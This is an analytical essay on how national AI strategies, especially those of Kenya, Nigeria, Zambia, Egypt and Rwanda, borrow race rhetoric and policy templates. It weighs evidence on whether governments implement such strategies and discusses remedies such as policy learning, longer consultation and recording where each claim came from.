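In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Nigeria's 2024 AI strategy says that the nations leading in AI's application "will rule the emerging world". It cites a source for this, but the wording is close enough to suggest that it derives from Putin's remark, perhaps through several intermediaries. The added word "application" makes the claim more encouraging for a country that does not build frontier models.

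Business strategy is another source of race language. The Nigerian draft compares national AI strategies to the plans companies make to gain a lasting advantage over competitors, and the references in NCAIR's 2025 version include two PwC texts on "national competitive advantage". The comparison is weak because a company loses sales when a rival improves, but Nigeria loses nothing if Ghana's hospitals get better at reading X-rays. In 1994, the economist Paul Krugman made this objection to talk of national competitiveness.

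Race language is also common in Europe. *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) analyses 22 strategies from 21 European countries, totalling 1,068 pages and published between September 2017 and February 2020. It groups passages that appeal to emotion by their purpose. Some attach values such as fairness to AI. Others make AI familiar or a matter of national pride, as when the Czech strategy mentions that a Czech writer coined the word "robot". A third group combines hope and fear to persuade readers to act. The Belgian strategy, for example, promises more time for family and creativity, then warns a few lines later that Belgium is "at risk of falling behind".

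The researchers then scored the sentences with VADER, a program that uses a list of positive and negative words. Most sentences were neutral or positive, but negative ones recurred in nearly every document. Iceland's warnings come early, Belgium's and Austria's recur throughout, and Germany's strategy becomes more emotional towards the end. VADER was designed for social media and may score ordinary technical words such as "risk" as emotional, so the close reading is better evidence than the scores.

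Bucher and her co-authors also interviewed three policy advisers, and one of them sat in on three drafting committees for six months. One adviser said that in one country the president had "imposed the rhetoric", and that another country wanted to be an innovation hub for its region. In such cases the message comes from the top of a government, even if it closely resembles a neighbouring country's. The study suggests that strategies also resemble each other because familiar, general language exposes officials to less criticism than an unusual national plan would.

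The strategies often describe AI as a tide to which countries must respond. This shifts the question from whether and where to use AI to how fast to adopt it. Bucher and colleagues did not measure how readers felt or what they did afterwards, and the documents they studied are all European and predate ChatGPT.

Ndaka's *AI – Ready?* examines the first three AI strategies published in Africa, those of Egypt, Mauritius and Rwanda. She finds that they frame AI mainly in terms of the economy and innovation, and less in terms of ethics. She connects this with techno-optimism, the belief that technology can solve social problems and that everyone will share the benefits. She argues that the strategies pay too little attention to who gains when companies turn Africans' data into products, and that African governments are passively repeating ideas from richer countries.

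The imbalance Ndaka describes is plausible, and the Kenyan and Nigerian texts share it. Her charge of passivity is harder to support from three finished documents without drafting records. The study of Rwanda's and Ghana's policies found that Rwanda had its own reasons for controlling data and chose its partners accordingly. Egypt has also moved governance to the front of its strategy since the edition Ndaka examined.

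Most strategies state an ambition to lead, which is easiest to test against a country's starting point. The Nigerian draft reports that the country ranked 103rd of 193 on Oxford Insights' index, 61st of 62 on the Global AI Index and last of 25 on a third list. The same draft sets out a vision of becoming "a global leader" over 2024 to 2028. The final version keeps that aim, according to the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), a database entry.

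Nigeria's drafters summarise a Boston Consulting Group template that sorts countries into "industry leaders", "specialists" and "national enablers". National enablers, the more modest choice, use AI mainly to improve life at home. The drafters do not explain why this category would not suit Nigeria.

Kenya's January draft set the goal of becoming "a global leader in AI model development", but the vision published in March was to become a regional leader. At the launch the minister still promised that Kenya would "not be a spectator", according to *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched*, from the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy. According to Zambia Monitor's *Zambia launches artificial intelligence strategy to boost digital economy*, Mutati presented Zambia as a leader partly on the grounds that few African governments had a strategy,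 which treats publishing one as a form of leadership.

Ministers have practical reasons to talk this way. Countries do compete for data centres, investors and skilled people, and a bold aim can win a minister the attention of colleagues who control the money. In an interview, one adviser told Bucher and her co-authors that the rhetoric "needed to be ambitious" so that others would understand how much AI could change.

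The World Bank agrees that developing countries should start now, but advises them not to copy rich countries' concern with winning a contest to build the most advanced systems. It points out that the countries that gained most from earlier technologies often had not invented them, but had the foundations in place and quickly found uses for them.

### The same ingredients everywhere

Strategies also tend to list the same requirements. The OECD's summary *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Zambia 2024–2026* (2026) lists Zambia's priorities as skills, digital infrastructure, data, research and use in particular sectors. Its summary for Kenya lists much the same priorities, plus investment. Nigeria's drafters cite a Google report, *AI Sprinters*, that recommends cloud-first policies, national skills programmes, modern data systems and regulation that enables AI.

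More than 20 of the 151 entries in NCAIR's list of contributors are people from Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Huawei. It makes sense to consult companies that run much of the infrastructure, and universities supplied more names than these companies did. But a company has a reason to present what it sells as essential, as Google does with cloud services, so officials should ask for other evidence.

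These lists rest on the belief that the same inputs produce the same ability to use AI wherever a government supplies them. The World Bank gives several counterexamples. A British system for sorting patients with suspected COVID-19 performed much worse on data from Vietnam, where the patients were different. A tool that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected over 20% of nurses' images because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training data. In Kenya, an AI assistant on WhatsApp gave small businesses advice on stock and marketing, but it helped only those already doing well.

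Such cases lack what the Bank calls *complements*, the conditions that make a technology useful. Some are digital, such as data in local languages, and others are basic. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools have no regular electricity, 68% have no consistent internet access, and 89% of ten-year-olds cannot read a simple text. A government that buys computing power before dealing with these problems may find that few people can use it.

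The Bank therefore recommends three steps, each of which needs more money and skill than the last:

1. **Adopt** existing tools, such as a chatbot that gives farmers advice by voice call.
2. **Adapt** tools to local languages, laws and conditions, usually by building on a model that its developer has released for others to modify.
3. **Advance** the technology by building new models and the infrastructure behind them.

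The Bank thinks every country should take the first two steps, but only a few can expect to compete at the third. Most of the benefit for developing countries would come from adapting. This is a change from the Bank's 2025 handbook, which included a question about how a country could become a leader in AI.

The five strategies do not always make clear whether a country plans to adapt an existing model, the second step, or build its own, the third. Egypt's "national foundational model" could be an existing model trained further on Egyptian Arabic or one built from nothing, which would cost far more. Kenya's ambition to develop models is similarly ambiguous, though its draft defines small language models, which need much less computing power. Canada already has a frontier developer, yet its main target is for more businesses to use AI, so a country at the third step can still have work to do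 on the first.

Nigeria's draft plan for computing centres takes account of local conditions. The centres would draw less than half their power from the national grid and the rest from clean energy, so that households do not go short. The draft also reports that Nigerian download speeds average about 35 megabits per second, compared with 93 worldwide.

Governments have reasons to start building before every foundation is in place. Relying on models from a few American and Chinese companies leaves a country exposed to their decisions, and the Bank acknowledges that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen since 2020. If that continues, adapting other people's models will become harder. Global models also serve many languages badly, so the African company Lelapa AI trained InkubaLM from scratch in five African languages. Malaysia's experience, however, supports the Bank's order,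 since the country assembled and manufactured chips for decades before a local company launched a 7-nanometre design in 2025. The United Arab Emirates, with much more money to spend, was able to build its own Falcon models early.

"Adopt, adapt, advance" could itself become a phrase that drafters copy. Adoption, the first step, is not automatically safe, because few AI tools for health have been evaluated well enough to justify large-scale use. Kenya's draft has a sequence close to the Bank's, with policy, infrastructure and skills before research hubs and pilot projects. Officials would need the promised monitoring framework by the time of the pilots to decide which tools to keep.

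## When borrowing helps a government and when it harms

Critics of template borrowing mostly object to what copying does to policy, and much less to the copied sentences themselves. Onunwa and Shehu (2025), in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, a review of twenty countries by a British content agency, warn against frameworks "borrowed wholesale from other regions with little regard for local context". Their complaint, like similar ones, rests on five premises:

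1. National AI strategies take over content from outside the country.
2. That content carries beliefs about AI.
3. Nobody in the country checks those beliefs.
4. Some of the beliefs are false or do not suit the country.
5. Strategies affect what governments do.

If all five are true of a strategy, borrowing has probably harmed the country. If any is false, the argument fails for that strategy, although drafting it may still have wasted time and money.

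### Outside content and local checks

There is strong evidence that lists of principles and some figures came from outside, but only weak evidence that the usual headings did, so critics have to make their case passage by passage.

Governments can also change the meaning of what they borrow. Rwanda adopted widely shared principles but tied control over data to its own history. Forecasts are harder to reinterpret. PwC's $15.7 trillion forecast means the same in Nairobi as in London, although drafters often drop the conditions attached to it.

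Kenya and Zambia are the best counterexamples to the claim that governments borrow without checking. The Global Center on AI Governance points out that both governments assessed their country's situation before drafting. Kenya used the results of UNESCO's questionnaire and its own list of strengths and limitations, and Zambia matched each challenge it found with an objective. These assessments were substantive, but they examined each country's circumstances more than the borrowed beliefs. An assessment can show that Zambia lacks AI specialists without testing whether AI will bring the growth that is supposed to justify training them.

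Outsiders can also wrongly assume that drafters made something up, such as the chip factory in Kenya's strategy. The Global Center on AI Governance mentions a recent partnership between an American government trade agency and a Kenyan company to build a chip plant in Nairobi, which is probably where the idea came from. The partnership doesn't explain how the plant would get reliable power and water.

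### False beliefs and beliefs that do not fit

Some borrowed claims are false wherever a government repeats them, such as the figures in Kenya's draft that credit Africa with the gains of a much larger region. Others are reasonable in one country but unsuitable in another, and these are harder to judge because they depend on whether the country has what the plan needs.

Officials from 12 African countries discussed this kind of mismatch at a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi organised by the OECD and the French and British governments. According to the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, farming employs roughly 45–60% of the continent's workers. AI advice for farmers depends less on the most advanced models than on soil maps, weather data, market prices and a source of advice that farmers already trust. Smallholders are rarely willing or able to pay for it, so a strategy that relies on startups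 selling it to them is unlikely to work, even if the same plan suits large farms elsewhere.

Timetables can be unsuitable too. Zambia divided its plan into the first 100 days, the first year and the second year. The Global Center on AI Governance considers the goals too ambitious for two years, because reliable electricity and rural internet access will take much longer.

The main difficulty for critics is deciding what to compare a borrowed strategy with. The fair comparison is what the same ministry would have written with the same staff and no template, rather than an ideal local strategy. Without a template, a small team could easily forget privacy or bias altogether. Local beliefs can also be wrong, and a minister can wrongly expect the country to lead the continent without having borrowed the idea. By this standard, borrowing does harm when it adds a mistake the drafters would not otherwise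 have made, or when it replaces something they knew better than the template's writers.

Governments sometimes question the common ambition to train a model on the scale of the leading ones. While developing Atlas, a language model for Nigeria's three major languages and Nigerian-accented English, Nigerian officials recognised that this would often cost too much. They put more emphasis on good local data and on models for particular sectors, such as farming and health, according to the OECD.

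### Do governments carry out their strategies?

France provides the clearest evidence that a strategy can change what a government does. The national audit court, the Cour des comptes, examined the French strategy in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The state spent about €1.3 billion on the first phase, from 2018 to 2022, though it tracked the spending poorly. The money helped create research centres and new computing facilities. France now has more than 1,000 AI startups, twice as many as in 2021, though the worldwide boom in AI must explain part of that growth.

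The second phase went less smoothly. The government launched it without evaluating the first, and budgeted €1.1 billion for 2023 to 2025, a third less than it had announced. By 30 June 2025 it had used 35% of that budget. The planners had not foreseen ChatGPT, and then moved money to generative AI. The phase was supposed to spread AI through the economy, but the Cour des comptes found that support for companies adopting it was very modest and that the promised acceleration did not happen.

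Liu, Moshirian and colleagues ran a broader test in *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, using AI patents from 42 countries. They compared inventors before and after their governments adopted national AI policies, with inventors in countries without such policies as a control group. They counted a patent as novel if its text did not resemble that of comparable AI patents. Novel patents are riskier, since they are more likely to become breakthroughs but also more likely never to be cited.

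Liu and colleagues found that after a government adopted an AI policy, inventors there produced more novel patents. The number and average quality of their patents fell relative to the control group, then began to recover after about three years. This is good evidence that AI policy affects what researchers do. It is weaker evidence about strategies, because Liu and colleagues also counted research grants, scholarships and computing programmes as policies, and governments might have funded some of these without a strategy.

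The link is more direct in Egypt, whose 2025 strategy called for a national foundational model. Public bodies there now use Karnak, an Arabic language model, to process documents and support services.

Hungary shows how little public evidence there may be that a government carried out its strategy. The country's 2020 strategy has 71 goals, and *Hungary and AI* (Ferenczy, 2025), a student paper, tracked 22 of the most specific and measurable. Public funding data existed for only half of these, and three projects accounted for 98% of the documented money. The government had held none of the reviews it planned to hold every two years. Some spending may be missing from public records, but the goals left out of the study were vaguer and probably even harder to trace.

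Onunwa and Shehu scored each of the twenty African countries on twelve criteria, including budgets, laws, monitoring and public participation, for a total out of 24. Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest, with 20 each, and Botswana, which had no strategy yet, scored lowest, with 3. Few governments had an AI budget covering several years, most strategies had no system for reporting progress, and no country had a binding general law on AI. In Benin, most of the strategy's 123 actions were still at the planning stage.

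The scores are only a rough guide. Tanzania's total appears as both 10 and 13. Countries gain points for foreign investment and wide participation, which a government can have without carrying out its plan. South Africa scored 19 about six months before its minister withdrew the draft policy. Kenya scored well partly because Onunwa and Shehu treat the 152 billion shillings as money the government has committed, although they elsewhere call the sum an estimate. Ethiopia's figure is smaller but firmer. Its 2025 federal budget gave the country's AI institute 1.13 billion birr, about $7.7 million.

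The newest evidence comes from EUROSAI, the European organisation of state audit bodies. Between May 2024 and December 2025, members from eleven European countries and Israel compared their governments' preparations for AI. In the resulting *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), eight of ten countries said their plans referred to all five of the OECD's values-based principles, but only five of eleven had a defined AI budget, and only about half had published AI guidelines. Referring to principles is quick, while guidelines and budgets require officials to make decisions about their own institutions. Lithuania drafted a strategy in 2019 that its government never approved. In Brazil, the federal audit court (TCU) found flaws in the national AI strategy that could compromise its implementation.

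The officials in Nairobi described similar obstacles. They lacked skilled staff, computing power and good data, and money often ran out after the pilot phase, when systems still need monitoring and retraining. Foreign aid, which pays for much of this work, is falling. Ministries also have trouble coordinating, and most governments are still developing ways to track progress.

Governments usually carry out some parts of a strategy and neglect others. In the five countries that gave the auditors a breakdown of their AI spending, infrastructure and computing often took the largest share, and rules and oversight took a small one. France made more progress on research and computing than on training. A mistaken belief about growth or computing power is therefore likely to do more harm than a vague ethics chapter, because governments are more likely to act on it.

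Omissions from a borrowed strategy can do harm even if the government ignores what the strategy contains. Hospitals will buy foreign software and officials will use chatbots even if the planned data centres are never built, so it still matters if nobody has decided who can suspend a faulty system.

If governments rarely carry out their strategies, false assumptions do less harm, but writing the strategies still takes time from other work. Nigeria's drafting workshop lasted four days and had more than 120 participants, which adds up to about 480 working days, or roughly two years of one person's time, before anyone had finished a draft. Some of that time was useful in itself, since participants may go on to work together. But the Global Center on AI Governance warns that many African governments are building AI strategies on earlier digital plans that they never carried out, and that the focus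 on AI can crowd out other useful technology. In a small ministry, the officials who write the strategy may be the same people who should be enforcing the data protection law.

### What governments gain by borrowing

Every country in the European audit, including France and Switzerland, reported a shortage of AI experts, so poorer countries are unlikely to find enough to staff a ministry. A template saves their few specialists from redoing work that others have already done, such as defining AI. This is worthwhile only if the specialists spend the time saved on what only they know, such as which clinics have electricity.

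Similar rules also make it easier to work across borders. A company that sells medical software in both Ghana and Kenya can design it once if the two countries define personal data in the same way. Benin, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire worked together on a voice model for Fon, a West African language, and such projects are simpler when partners can share data under common safeguards. A country that writes its own definition, even a better one, could leave its researchers unable to join.

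Another advantage of international texts on rights is that ministers did not write them to suit themselves. A citizen or journalist can point to a principle the government has publicly accepted and ask why a ministry is ignoring it, which is especially useful where local protection of rights is weak.

Borrowing is also fast. Working out a standard of rights from first principles can take years, and companies would be collecting personal data in the meantime.

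### Nigeria's version of European data protection law

Nigeria's data protection regulation shows both these advantages and the drawbacks of borrowing. The government issued it in 2019, a year after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. A regulation is a better test than a strategy because it creates duties, so we can see which of the GDPR's duties the drafters kept. The Nigerian column is based on Techpoint Africa's account.

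| Subject | EU regulation | Nigeria's 2019 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, consent, erasure of data, transfers abroad | Included | Included, sometimes almost word for word |
| Data breaches | Organisations must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours | No duty to report |
| Penalties | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No strong penalties |
| Children's data | Special protection | Left out |
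| Automated decisions | Limits on important decisions that software makes alone | Left out |

Copying gave Nigeria a structure for an area of law that had been vague. Companies paid more attention to how they handled personal data, the public became more aware of privacy, and a small industry of data protection officers and consultants grew up. Techpoint Africa gives no figures for these gains, so their size is unclear. Still, Nigerian officials probably could not have achieved them as quickly by writing their own text.

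The drafters kept the parts that needed only good wording and left out several that needed a regulator able to receive reports of data breaches, investigate them and impose fines. The most important omission for AI is protection from automated decisions. If a bank used software to refuse loans, for example, the regulation's borrowed definitions would make its customers "data subjects", but the regulation would not protect them from the software's decision.

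Nigeria passed a fuller Data Protection Act in 2023, which covers breaches, children's data and automated decisions, so the gaps in the copied text lasted about four years. This supports borrowing as a way to start, provided someone revises the text later. A strategy is easier to leave unfinished than a law, because no customer or court depends on it. Kiito Shilongo of Mozilla notes that African strategies mention ethics and human rights, but asks, "where are the institutions to ensure these things?"

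### Remedies and their limits

**Policy learning** means using what a government already knows from its own laws, past projects and neighbouring fields. It counters the habit of treating AI as so exceptional that governments must start from scratch, which leads to duplicate institutions and more work for consultants. Zambia's Data Protection Act, for example, already protects people from decisions with legal effects that are based only on automated processing, and a 2014 law in Botswana recognises contracts between a person and an automated system. Drafters who began with such laws could ask what they fail to cover, which is more useful than asking which principles to list. The OECD gives similar advice and adds that enforcing existing laws better may achieve more than creating new institutions.

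Old laws do not cover everything, however. Zambia's rule applies to decisions that use personal data, so it would not cover a model that finds weaknesses in a bank's network. Many regulators also lack the power or money to audit algorithms. Some governments hope to learn through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. These can show how one product treats its customers but little about its effects on the economy. Officials also change jobs after elections and take their experience with them.

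Shilongo's main proposal is longer consultation. She also points out that the EU lets people outside its borders respond if they expect a policy to affect them. More time would help farmers' groups and small organisations that cannot respond within a month. But it achieves little if only well-connected people know about the consultation, or if the ministry has already decided what it wants. Ministries would also need to publicise consultations widely, publish the responses and explain what they had changed.

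A ministry could also record where each passage came from. For every figure, target and claim about risk, the record would give the source, its date, the official who read it and any local evidence. With such a record, officials might have caught the mistaken figures for Africa in Kenya's draft. At two hours per claim, one official could document fifty claims in about two and a half weeks.

The record would miss ideas that arrive in conversation, such as when a donor's adviser suggests an institution from their own country. Officials could also fill it in afterwards with sources chosen to fit the text, or ask a chatbot to do it. Publishing the record with the draft would make this riskier, because outsiders could check a sample.

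Better safety content in the templates would reach the most governments for the least effort, because templates spread improvements as well as mistakes. Egypt's guidelines, which very probably took their three categories of risk from the international safety report, show that safety content can spread this way. The next opportunity is the AI Policy Toolkit that the OECD is developing, partly from the discussions in Nairobi. The advice recorded in those discussions favours regulating uses of AI according to their risk, with stricter oversight for health, justice and biometric identification. If the toolkit goes no further, governments will again learn how to classify uses of AI but not what to ask about the general-purpose models behind them.

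Templates would probably work better if they contained questions instead of model paragraphs, which drafters can paste without thinking. One question could be who has the power to suspend a public AI system. The Global Center on AI Governance suggests that Kenya could have called for an African AI safety and security institute, which would let small countries share specialists. The institute would need steady funding at a time when aid is falling.

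Governments can copy new wording as another list, as happened with "existential risks" in Nigeria's draft. A safety question in a template will change little unless governments must name an official and a sum of money in their answer.
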